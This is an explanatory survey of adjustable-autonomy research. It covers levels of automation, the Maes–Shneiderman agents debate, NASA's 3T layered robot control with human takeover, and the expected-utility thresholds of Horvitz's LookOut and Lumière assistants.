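# Adjustable autonomy: how agent researchers shared control between people and software agents

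## What adjustable autonomy is and where the research came from

Adjustable autonomy is a way of building robots and software agents (programs that carry out tasks for someone without step-by-step instructions) so that their independence can change while they run. The agent makes some decisions itself and leaves others to a person or another agent. Researchers in robotics, multi-agent systems and human-computer interaction began studying the idea under this name in the late 1990s, for systems as different as spacecraft and office calendars.

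The problem is easiest to see in a calendar. Suppose an assistant program keeps the diary of a manager who is due to meet four colleagues at three o'clock, and at ten to three she is still across town. The program can move the meeting to half past three and tell everyone, but she may overrule it because she had already arranged for a deputy to start without her. It can message her to ask what to do, but her colleagues may be left waiting while she drives and ignores her phone. Or it can wait five minutes in case she turns up. None of these options is always right. Asking is little trouble if she is at her desk but achieves nothing if she is on a motorway. Moving the meeting does no harm if it is a weekly catch-up, but it may if one of the four has flown in for it.

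That scene illustrates most of the vocabulary. When the manager gave the program her diary to run, she delegated a task, with limits, some stated and some assumed, on how the program may carry it out. When the program asks her whether to move the meeting, it transfers control to her. A transfer of control hands the right to make one decision from the agent to a person, or back again. If she puts the meeting back to three o'clock, she overrides the program. In an override, a person stops, reverses or replaces something the agent did or decided. A related idea, mixed-initiative interaction, covers joint work in which either side may take the next step, ask a question or propose a change, as when the manager and the program rearrange a whole week together.

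Many of these systems choose between acting, asking and waiting by comparing the expected utility of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the manager will almost certainly be late, and keeping four people waiting is worse than postponing the meeting needlessly, moving the meeting has a higher expected utility than leaving it alone.

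Definitions of adjustable autonomy differ on who does the adjusting. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) define it as the strategies an agent uses to choose who makes each decision (itself, its user or another agent). The term is generally used more broadly, and in many robot systems the operator raises or lowers the level of autonomy.

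### Levels of automation, and the trouble with taking over

The question of how to split work between a person and a computer is older than software agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, took it up for remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and handle objects there. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot to replace them, so the practical course was to add some computer help to a machine that a person steered from the surface. Their study runs to 188 pages. Later researchers mostly remember one thing from it, a scale of ten levels from full manual control to full machine control. Four of the steps, applied to the late manager, look like this:

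- Level 2: the computer lays out the options (postpone, cancel, start without her) and she picks one.
- Level 5: the computer picks an option and carries it out if she approves.
- Level 6: the computer picks an option and informs her in plenty of time to stop it.
- Level 10: the computer decides whether to do anything, does it, and tells her only if it decides she should know.

The step from level five to level six reverses the effect of her silence. If she doesn't answer the message, the meeting stays where it was at level five but moves at level six. The scale is useful for describing a fixed arrangement, but a designer can't use it to decide when a running system should change levels or who should make the change. Researchers later disputed whether levels are a sensible thing to design with at all.

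In the MIT laboratory where the scale originated, operators were already switching between manual and computer control of an experimental mechanical arm. The arm could run stored sequences of commands. For example, an operator could teach it to twist a nut, pull, check from the force on the arm whether the nut had come free, and drop it in a box. The operator could then run the whole sequence by pressing one button, and take back control by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. While the computer drove the arm, the arm and the stick ended up in different positions, so the system had a separate "takeover" state to remove the mismatch before the person could steer.

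In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a similar mismatch in the operator's mind. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers tended to regard the human operator as unreliable and to automate as much as they could. The operator was left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

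Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings the process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions. Someone who has only been watching may make it oscillate around the target, just when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better control than usual. The person taking over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but a person who has to step in at once must act without that knowledge.

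People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company installs the computer because it decides faster, and on more variables, than a person can, so the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge pointed out that if somebody must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where these are technically inferior. She also cited an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer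 as well.

Her paper is only a few pages long and reports no trial of her own. It draws on other people's studies and some shop-floor experience, such as the plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. Others saw the same problem. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), part of an American review of research needs, describes the same kind of job, with very high responsibility and very little to do. Her point about operators losing track of the current situation also applies to managing a calendar, though her point about hand skills decaying does not. A manager who gets a one-line question from her assistant at ten to three has to reconstruct who is coming and why before she can answer sensibly. If an agent rarely asks questions, the person it asks will usually have lost track in the same way.

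Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if management dismissed that idea. The first suggestion is in effect a scheduled transfer of control, made for the operator's benefit at a time when the machine doesn't need help.

### Agents against direct manipulation

By the mid-1990s the argument had reached personal computers. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated it publicly twice in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates. Shneiderman had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act on them in small reversible steps and see the effect at once. His FilmFinder showed about 1,500 films on one screen as coloured dots, which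 the user narrowed down by dragging sliders for length, year or actor. The case for direct manipulation, according to the press release for the second debate (CHI 97, 1997), was that users want control and a sense of accomplishment, whereas agents work autonomously.

Maes answered that people had too little attention for the growing number of things they had to keep track of. She said that the Web changed constantly and had no structure that could be mapped, and that new computer users could not program their video recorders. Overloaded people delegate, she argued, as professors do to students. She proposed delegating to software that has information about its user's habits, keeps running while the user does something else, and acts without being asked. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A student might tell it to sell a U2 album within two months, ask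 for $12 at first, accept no less than $9, and hold the price until near the deadline. Two hundred people had tried it. Kasbah is an unusually simple example of delegation because the user sets the limits in advance and the worst result is a sale at the minimum price.

Shneiderman's main objection was that people who cannot predict what a system will do stop feeling responsible for the result. He argued that talk of "intelligent" agents also encourages them to blame the computer when a programmer or an operator was at fault. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he added, operators who are unsure what the automation will do switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped. An accident during the debate gave him his best illustration. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was photographing the debate with it, and almost every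 picture came out blurred because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, himself for not explaining the camera, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the debate's billing suggested. Maes said that agents complement a good direct-manipulation interface, that users must be able to bypass the agent, and that they should never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms below the surface, as in a car engine, provided that the part the user touches stayed predictable. He also repeatedly asked for measurements of real users doing real tasks, and he had the stronger case there. Both sides relied on demonstrations and analogies, and neither compared the same task done with and without an agent.

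When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had kept to applications where mistakes do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. That was a reasonable way to choose a research project, but it does not help with the manager's diary, where the same action can matter little one day and a lot another, and the agent needs some way to tell which before it acts. Shneiderman complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics.

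### 1999: a symposium and a magazine feature

Two years later, on 22–24 March 1999, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a spring symposium at Stanford University devoted to the supervision of agents. AAAI published the papers as *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, credited to David Musliner and Barney Pell. Of some two dozen papers, several concerned space, including one on operating the planned Next Generation Space Telescope. Others dealt with oil refineries, manufacturing cells, remotely driven vehicles, a route adviser for drivers and an agent that manages a person's plans. A few were theoretical, on norms or levels of delegation.

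The participants all assumed that an agent's independence should change with the situation, but their reasons differed by field. Space operations were losing staff while the automation grew more capable, and the remaining people needed ways to work with it. Refinery engineers worried about unanticipated abnormal events. Designers of interface agents had a concern closer to Shneiderman's, that many people would not rely on agents because they did not trust them or disliked the sense of losing control.

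Two agencies in particular funded the research. NASA was trying to cut the cost of missions from billions of dollars to under $100 million, and a spacecraft that operates autonomously needs fewer people on the ground. It had launched its Deep Space One probe the previous autumn as part of that effort. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, supported much of the work on teams of software agents.

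The other founding text of 1999 came directly out of the Maes–Shneiderman argument. In *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Marti Hearst introduced three essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues under the title *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, and proposed mixed-initiative interaction as a more productive way to frame the argument. She defined it as a flexible strategy in which the human and the computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. Her example was AIDE, a statistics assistant that suggests what to examine next in a dataset and also takes direction from the analyst. The word "initiative" came from research on dialogue, where a speaker has the initiative when free to choose what to say rather than bound to answer the other person.

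James Allen's essay classified the kinds of mixed-initiative dialogue and summarised several years of work on mixed-initiative planning systems. In *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued for combining direct control and automation rather than choosing between the two camps, using probabilities to handle what the computer does not know about its user. The same year, his *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* demonstrated the idea in LookOut, a scheduling assistant that weighs whether to act, ask or do nothing. Curry Guinn's essay addressed evaluation, which Hearst called difficult and Shneiderman demanded in another form.

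The literature that followed is sizeable, and its terms vary. In *Adjustable Autonomy*, Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019) reviewed 171 papers and examined 78 of them in detail. Their references include "sliding autonomy" and "adaptive autonomy" as names for much the same thing.

### Whether anyone is there to answer

Mixed-initiative interaction and adjustable autonomy overlap so much that some authors use both terms for one system. They differ most clearly in what researchers assumed about the person. Hearst's definition makes sense only if both parties are present and paying attention, since somebody has to be available at "the most appropriate time". Horvitz's *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) still described the core of the problem as joint activity, in which two parties work on a shared goal and have to reach a common understanding of the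 setting, the goal and the timing of each one's contribution. This is harder when the user is busy or distracted, and impossible when the user is absent.

Researchers on adjustable autonomy found it increasingly hard to count on the user to respond. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes personal assistants that worked inside a human organisation, where each one represented its owner to other people and coordinated with the other assistants. The owner might be travelling or in another meeting when a decision came up, and everyone else involved had to wait until someone made it. An assistant that always asked was therefore no safer than one that never did, because an unanswered question held up the whole group. Maheswaran and colleagues define the subject by the moments at which an action is required, so their definition includes the deadline.

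The communities were never clearly separate, and some of the earliest adjustable-autonomy work was done with people nearby. Since 1994, five years before the symposium, engineers building control software for robots and other machines at NASA's Johnson Space Center had repeatedly found reasons to change how much those machines did alone.

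## Layered robot control at NASA's Johnson Space Center

Engineers at Johnson and its contractor TRACLabs/Metrica controlled mobile robots, mechanical arms and equipment for recycling air and water with software called 3T, named for its three tiers. They had designed 3T for robots that work alone, but the sensors and arms of the time were not good enough for many useful jobs. People steering a robot from far away also faced a delay between seeing something and acting on it. The engineers ended up giving people control at every level, down to driving machines that were meant to run by themselves. In late 1995 they began turning these improvised arrangements into general tools. Their main rule was to design a machine for full autonomy and then relax that autonomy one layer at a time, starting from the top.

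### Three layers

The bottom layer of 3T consists of skills, which are small programs tied to particular hardware. A skill reads sensors and drives motors or valves in a fast loop to reach or hold some condition. One skill might adjust the flow of acid into a tank to keep its pH steady, and another might close a robot's hand around a tool.

A sequencer above the skills switches them on and off in the order a task requires and checks the results. To warm a chamber, it might turn on a heater and, if the temperature does not rise, turn on a second one. Its instructions come in units called Reactive Action Packages, or RAPs, which hold the methods for each task. The top layer, a planner, works out which tasks will achieve a goal, who or what should do each one, and when, given limits on time and on resources such as oxygen.

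*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) describes a job that used all three layers. In autumn 1997, four people were living in a sealed chamber at Johnson, with plants growing in a separate chamber. Every four days an incinerator burned solid waste, using oxygen the crew could have breathed and giving off carbon dioxide the plants could absorb. The planner scheduled the burn for a time when nobody needed the airlock for planting or harvesting, and divided the stored oxygen between the crew and the incinerator. During the burn, the sequencer moved gas to keep the oxygen level in the airlock steady. It also checked for warning conditions and ran a recovery procedure if it found one. The skills operated the gas-transfer hardware and recorded the readings.

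Information also travels upwards. When the sequencer activates a set of skills, it also activates event monitors, which report when some condition in the world has changed. The sequencer stops or replaces the skills when a monitor reports the expected change, when too much time has passed, or when the planner sends a new plan. If one method fails, the sequencer can try another, and if a whole task fails, the planner can build a different plan. For this to work, a skill has to report when conditions have moved outside the range it can handle. Otherwise it may, for example, keep adjusting a valve long after the adjustments have stopped helping.

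### Where a person can step in

A person can join in at any of these layers or below all of them. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues matched degrees of human control to the parts of 3T in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997). The table follows their scheme and adds what the software must track in each case.

| Where the person steps in | What the person does | What the software must keep track of |
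|---|---|---|
| Planner | Sets goals and changes the plan | Who has each task, and whether they have finished it |
| Sequencer | Stops the robot, rearranges its tasks or does one step personally | Which steps are complete, and what else changed along the way |
| Skills | Steers, while a skill keeps the robot clear of obstacles | Where the machine is now, and whether the intended change has happened |
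| Motors | Drives every movement directly, bypassing 3T | The machine and its surroundings, from sensors alone |

The software has to infer more in the cases near the bottom of the table. Changing a goal gives the planner the new information directly, but when someone drives an arm by its motors, 3T gets no information about the purpose of the movement.

The skills needed little change. A skill that moves an arm while avoiding obstacles works the same way whether its target comes from another program or from a person's controls. The developers had also written separate skills for acting and for monitoring, so a person could take over the acting while the monitoring skills kept running. Kortenkamp and colleagues regarded this separation as a key contribution of their architecture.

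The 3T team tried its system on the space shuttle's robot arm. Flight controllers on the ground normally follow the astronauts' procedures step by step, looking for malfunctions and missed steps. The team built an assistant that did the same by checking the shuttle's telemetry for signs that the crew had begun each procedure. It followed parts of two flights, in November 1996 and February 1997, without the crews' knowledge. Dorais and colleagues say that it kept up even when communications dropped out or the crew skipped a procedure, though they give no error rate. Astronauts who saw demonstrations in the spring of 1997 reacted well, but they asked the team to develop the interface for driving the arm by hand because the shuttle's electronics would not support autonomous operation for some time.

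### A proposal for Mars

Dorais and colleagues propose systems with adjustable autonomy, mainly for a crewed base on Mars. In their paper, a system's level of autonomy depends on how complex a command it accepts, how many of its subsystems it runs by itself, when it overrides manual control, and how long it runs alone. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has only one dimension, but a rover could score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, it might drive itself for months but accept only simple commands. A crew member might also take over its camera and leave the driving to the software.

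Their case rests largely on crew time. One timeline for a 600-day stay gave each person an hour a day to monitor, calibrate, maintain and repair the base's systems. In the sealed chamber at Johnson, the four crew members had spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though engineers supported them around the clock and they had far less equipment than a Mars base would need. Controllers on Earth could not simply take over the work, since a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back.

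The researchers also considered full autonomy impractical. They did not foresee any rover in the near future that could carry out an instruction such as "go out and find interesting samples for ten days." Much of the effort of building a fully autonomous system goes into situations it will probably never meet, and they argued that a system that can call a person for help is simpler to build. People would also want to intervene for their own reasons, for example to look more closely at a rock. The rover's software would then stay active to stop the driver from accidentally draining the batteries or turning the vehicle over.

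The paper describes a hypothetical day at the base. A robot carries trays of wheat seedlings into the plant chamber, and the crew lift them into place. Elsewhere, a crew member replaces a wick in the water processor by hand. The control software keeps running and raises an alert if, for example, the person forgets to switch off the evaporator first.

NASA had a second system of this kind, Remote Agent, which it was preparing for the Deep Space One probe. Controllers could send the probe traditional command sequences, send conditional sequences that the onboard software would carry out and repair, add commands to a plan already in progress, or let the probe plan for itself. Dorais and colleagues wanted to combine Remote Agent's long unattended operation with 3T's support for people working alongside the machine. Their aim was a system that needed people as little as possible but still let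 them do as much as possible with it. But every call for help uses crew time that the system is supposed to save, and the paper gives no method for deciding when a problem is worth an interruption.

### Ninety-one days in a sealed chamber

The best evidence for the proposal came from the 1997 test, the third phase of the Lunar/Mars Life Support Technology Project, which kept four people in the chamber for 91 days. The water system treated used wash water, urine and condensed humidity, first with biological processes and then with physical and chemical ones. Pickering and Edeen (1998) report in *Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III Water Recovery System Operation* that it supplied the crew with drinkable water throughout. 3T handled the gases, moving oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew, the plants and the incinerator day and night for 73 days.

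In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support control workstation. Gas transfer under 3T took six to eight hours of shift work a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each harvest, which came every 16 to 20 days. That adds up to about 18 to 20 hours a week, compared with at least 112 in the earlier tests. The comparison probably overstates how much time 3T saved, because the older figure covers the whole workstation and the newer one only gas transfer. Dorais and colleagues, who include the system's developers, also report hours of work, not how often people intervened.

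*Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, 1999) lists four reasons for people to intervene: uncontrollable events and novel operations, missing instruments, safety, and tactics that the users preferred. Where instruments were missing, for instance, the software had to request laboratory results from the engineers because no sensor could supply them. User preferences are the most awkward of the four for a designer, because people can want control when nothing has gone wrong, and the software cannot predict this from its own difficulties. For example, an engineer could switch off automatic control of the oxygen, try a different way of routing the gas, and then switch the automation back on.

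People could replace the automation at each layer. They could set the strategy in place of the planner, order the control actions in place of the sequencer, or operate individual hardware controllers. They could also change target values and alarm thresholds while the software ran. If they took a sensor out of use to calibrate it, the software adapted its control to work without it. A safety interlock could suspend all control. In manual mode, the monitoring software kept running and warned people about problems.

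The test also showed the developers that people who no longer watch individual readings need more than the ability to step in. They need to see what the software has done, what it was trying to achieve and whether that worked. The control programs did not provide this until the developers modified them to export their actions and the intended effects. Schreckenghost therefore began adding a fourth layer, the interaction layer, to 3T to collect information from the other three and combine it for a supervisor. She expected one person to supervise several different systems in different places, so the new layer also had to work remotely.

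The interaction layer let a supervisor follow a sequence of tasks as it ran, see which method the sequencer had chosen, and compare each action with its consequences. Logs let someone arriving in the morning reconstruct what had happened overnight. A supervisor could intervene by correcting the sequencer's memory or carrying out one of its tasks manually. These features partly answer Bainbridge's complaint about takeovers at short notice. By 1999 the display tools worked with the sequencer and the skills but not yet with the planner. Schreckenghost describes the tools' design but does not test whether they helped people take over faster or more accurately.

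### Handing control back

While a person is in control, the software's record of the world can go out of date. Kortenkamp and colleagues gave the example of someone who forgets to secure a fastener that the robot's next step depends on. They thought small side effects would be more common, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle than the robot's program expects. If the robot then resumes work from the old record, it may do something dangerous. The takeover state of the MIT arm only had to realign the arm and the control stick, but on a space station the mismatch could be in anything the person had touched.

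The team explored the problem in StationWorld, a simulated space station where a robot does jobs such as loading a light into a storage pouch. The user chooses between autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual operation, and can change the setting during a task. In semi-autonomous operation, the program prompts the user before each basic action to choose whether the person or the robot should carry it out.

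Suppose the user decides to control the grasp. The robot's left arm is already beside the light, so the sequencer tells the user what to do and waits for a monitor to report that the left arm has grasped something. The user commands the right arm by mistake and it picks up a fire extinguisher, so the sequencer keeps waiting. The user notices the mistake and grasps the light with the left arm, which completes the step. The robot then puts the light away, but its right arm is still holding the extinguisher. The software detects this because the method for a human-controlled grasp includes a visual check of the other arms, and the user can then tell the robot to put the extinguisher away.

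The check succeeded because a programmer had foreseen that a person might use the wrong arm. A general search of the surroundings would catch more kinds of mistakes, but it takes too much time and computing to run after every transfer of control. As a compromise, the software rechecked only what the person's actions were likely to have changed, such as every arm after a grasp. The team also wanted periodic monitors to detect unexpected changes.

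Some manual actions produce none of the signals that the software normally uses. If an electrical control is out of order and a person throws a manual switch instead, a camera may be able to confirm the change. If no sensor can detect the change, the person has to report it. People need to know what to report, so Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted the interface to display the robot's current record and the facts it still needed. At each handover, the software could check the conditions that the manual work was meant to achieve and prompt the person about any it could not confirm.

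The researchers hoped that the planner would eventually write a recovery plan for each situation, so that programmers would not have to anticipate every mistake. In 1997 they had only just begun this work. They had not yet applied the planner to transfers of control, and they did not measure how often the software's record was wrong after a transfer.

The gas-transfer system in the sealed chamber avoided part of the problem. People gave their manual commands through the 3T software, so it received the commands even when it was not choosing them. It did not overwrite them while manual control was active. This approach works for computer-controlled valves but not for a wick that someone changes by hand.

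### When the engineer is at home

Later tests at Johnson added the problem of finding the person who should handle a fault. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems*, describe a laboratory where 3T controlled equipment that used ion-exchange beds and ultraviolet lamps to bring recycled water up to drinking standard. The tests lasted 8 to 72 hours. One engineer, the Prime, was responsible for any fault that the software could not handle, and another served as Backup. In previous tests, the Prime had watched the readings when he was in his office and tried to check them every four hours when he was out. He was on call at night, but nothing detected faults automatically, so somebody had to notice the problem first.

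The new system gave each engineer a software assistant called Ariel, which passed on important events and paged him if he was away from his computer. A planner added the repair to his schedule. If he did not respond in time, it reassigned the job to the Backup and notified both of them.

The first fault, a loss of communication, happened at about 5:30 one morning. The group's only pager, which went to whoever was Prime that week, had a dead battery, so neither engineer learned of the fault until he got to work and logged in. The team concluded that everyone needed a pager and that critical alerts should also go out by other channels, such as email. They let engineers accept or refuse a task by replying from the pager. They also found that people relied on automatic paging so heavily that they no longer phoned each other. Since the repair had to be done in the laboratory, travel could account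 for up to half the time a task took.

The software also had to work out when the engineer had finished. If he did the job through a computer, it had direct evidence. Otherwise it relied on his location, which it inferred from his last login. That is weak evidence, because an engineer can be in the right room without having fixed anything. The location could also be wrong. In an early version, when someone logged out, the system reset that person's recorded location to the place of the previous login.

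3T later managed a year-long readiness test of a wastewater distiller. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* describes the distiller as running continuously by itself, while allowing people to take part in some or all of its operation. Members of the group also applied adjustable autonomy to the written procedures that astronauts follow. *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) proposed a format that states a procedure's goals and lets a computer, a person or any combination of the two carry it out. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) presented technology for raising the level of automation in increments. When people and software share a procedure, they work from the same list of steps, but a person or sensor still has to confirm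 that each manual step happened.

According to *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in most cases spaceflight engineers still saw software like this as an unacceptable risk and did not fly it.

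## LookOut: choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

The engineers at Johnson had no method for deciding when a problem was worth interrupting somebody for. Horvitz built one into LookOut, his 1999 assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When someone opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that the reader will want to check the calendar or schedule something. Depending on that probability, it prepares an appointment, asks whether the reader wants one, or does nothing.

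### From an email to a draft appointment

LookOut works in two phases. In the first, a text classifier examines the message and produces the probability. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It is a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature of the text a weight and adds up the weights to separate the two kinds of message. If someone opens the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stores that message as a new example of a relevant one. The user can set a schedule for retraining.

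The second phase runs if the probability is high enough or the user asks for it. LookOut searches the message for a date and time, counting "tomorrow" from the day the sender wrote the message. It then opens the calendar, fills in an appointment form and leaves the user to correct and save it. If it can't find a specific time, it shows only the day, week or month that best fits the message. Horvitz preferred an agent that does less but does it correctly, since undoing a bad guess takes effort.

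An offer of help can also come too early, while the person is still reading. Horvitz's group recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The delay grew with message length along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for long messages. LookOut uses this curve to time its offers, but it can also learn an individual's timing or wait for a fixed period the user chooses.

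Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles concern control. Users should be able to start or stop the service directly, and to finish or improve what the agent has begun. The agent's poor guesses should cause them little trouble. An agent that is unsure should ask the user, if the answer would be useful enough to justify the interruption.

LookOut's icon stays on the screen all the time so that users can click it to run the service on the current message when LookOut wrongly does nothing. In manual mode, LookOut never acts without a click, but it can put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would have acted. The user can then hover over the icon to see what it would have done. This lets people judge LookOut's behaviour before they give it more independence.

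In the automatic modes, LookOut opens windows by itself or has an animated character ask the question aloud. The user can answer "sure" or "go away". If the user doesn't answer, the character apologises and disappears after a wait that depends on how likely the user is to want help. Sounds such as "hmmm" extend the wait.

### The two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule something. LookOut has three options, and each has two possible outcomes, so the calculation needs six utilities. The values below are illustrative and do not come from Horvitz's paper.

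| Option | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Acting is best when the user wants the service and worst when the user doesn't. Asking is never the best result in either column, because even a welcome question takes a moment to answer, but it is never a disaster. The expected utility of each option weights its two values by p and 1 − p:

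- Act: 1.0p + 0(1 − p) = p
- Ask: 0.85p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.15p
- Do nothing: 0.3p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p, and the system should choose the option whose line is highest. The choice changes where two lines cross. For any two options, let g be the more intrusive option's gain over the other if the user wants the service, and l its loss relative to the other if the user doesn't. The more intrusive option is better when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, or equivalently, when p is greater than l / (g + l).

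Asking instead of doing nothing gains 0.55 if the user wants the service (0.85 − 0.3) and loses 0.2 if not (0.9 − 0.7). Asking is therefore better when the probability that the user wants the service is above 0.2 / 0.75, or about 0.27. Acting instead of asking gains 0.15 if the user wants the service and loses 0.7 if not, so the threshold for acting is 0.7 / 0.85, or about 0.82. The system does nothing below 0.27, asks between 0.27 and 0.82, and acts above 0.82.

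If the system could not ask, it would act when the probability was above 0.56 and otherwise do nothing. At 0.56, acting and doing nothing each have an expected utility of about 0.56, while asking has one of 0.78. Asking is most useful when the other two options have equal expected utility.

The thresholds change with the situation. Suppose the user is absorbed in other work, and the value of asking falls by 0.15 whatever the answer, to 0.70 or 0.55. The system now asks only when the probability is between 0.47 and 0.65. It stays silent more often, and it also acts without asking at some probabilities where it used to check first.

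That would be an odd way to treat a busy person if nothing else changed. In practice an unwanted window is also more disruptive to someone who is concentrating, as Horvitz pointed out. If its utility falls from 0 to −0.2, the upper threshold rises again to 0.71. (The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so a negative value does no harm.)

But a user in a hurry, such as someone about to leave for the airport, may lose more if LookOut fails to offer help they need. If the utility of wrongly doing nothing drops from 0.3 to 0.1 and the rest of the original table stays the same, the lower threshold falls from 0.27 to 0.21, so LookOut offers help at a lower probability that the user wants it. Being busy can therefore move the thresholds in either direction, and the software needs to distinguish between the ways a user can be busy.

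*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) generalises the rule from Horvitz's three options to any number. Some options may not be the best at any probability. In the example, if the penalty for asking were about 0.22 higher than in the original table, asking would never be the best option, and the system would only act or do nothing.

### Where the utilities come from

LookOut has default utilities, which a user can replace. A user can also set the two thresholds directly, which is much easier than putting a number on the annoyance of an unwanted question. However, fixed thresholds do not adjust when the user becomes busy. Adjusting them requires measuring how the utilities have changed, and the paper describes that change but does not measure it.

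A small error in these values can change what LookOut does. In the example, raising the value of a welcome question from 0.85 to 0.95 moves the upper threshold from 0.82 to 0.93, so at a probability of 0.9 LookOut asks instead of acting. Few people could say which of the two values describes them better.

The rule also depends on p being accurate. If LookOut gives 100 messages a probability of 0.9, the user should want the calendar for about 90 of them. Horvitz reports no test of this and no error rate for the classifier. The training set was balanced, but in most people's inboxes far fewer than half the messages call for an appointment, so the classifier could overestimate the need for help unless its designers corrected for the difference.

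The only evidence from users is the timing study. Horvitz describes its participants only as "several users" and plots a sample of data from one of them. He does not compare people scheduling meetings with and without LookOut, the kind of measurement Shneiderman had been asking for. The timing data also come from people opening the calendar themselves, who might prefer a different moment for an unrequested offer.

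LookOut could use rough numbers because its mistakes did little harm. It only drafted an appointment, and the user had to save it. The manager's assistant that moves a meeting for four colleagues also has to consider how the change affects them, and it may get no answer when it asks a question.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

An earlier project, Lumière, which started at Microsoft Research in 1993, had given Horvitz some evidence about the harm bad help can do. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described it in a 1998 paper, *The Lumière Project*. They gave people tasks in Excel and told them an experimental help system would occasionally offer advice. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who watched a copy of the person's screen and typed suggestions. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study.

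The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Their mistakes did more than distract people briefly, because people took bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. When the experts saw people trying those features, they concluded that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice along the same lines. With practice they became more cautious and worded their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

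This is a problem for any assistant that learns by watching people. Their actions after a suggestion are poor evidence of what they wanted before it. LookOut learns from whether someone opens the calendar, so it would need to separate out the times when it had prompted them to.

The researchers then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. It used a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to observable signs by probabilities. For example, if someone searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, the probability that they wanted help went up. When that probability passed a threshold, a small window offered advice without taking over the keyboard. The user could move the threshold with a slider in the window, labelled from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it closed with an apology, and the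 prototype did not offer help again until the problems it rated most likely changed.

Office 97 included a descendant of Lumière called the Office Assistant, whose default character was a talking paperclip widely known as Clippy. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), a Microsoft insider's account, the Office group built the assistant on code from Microsoft Bob, a short-lived earlier product, and was partly motivated by Horvitz's prototype.

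*Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019), a study of Clippy memes, describes Clippy as often hated during its lifetime and critically short on the ability to assist. According to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, experienced users found it condescending and new users grew tired of its repeated suggestions. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in Office XP and, Computerwoche reports, advertised that release with an anti-Clippy website where visitors could shoot rubber bands at the character.

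The Assistant left out the parts of Horvitz's method that decided when to interrupt, so its millions of users were not judging the full method. Horvitz and colleagues write that the Assistant covered thousands of possible goals but considered only a few recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. It also did not use the probability that someone needed help, or the expected utility of offering it, to decide when to step in. The Bayesian part was used only when the user asked for help.

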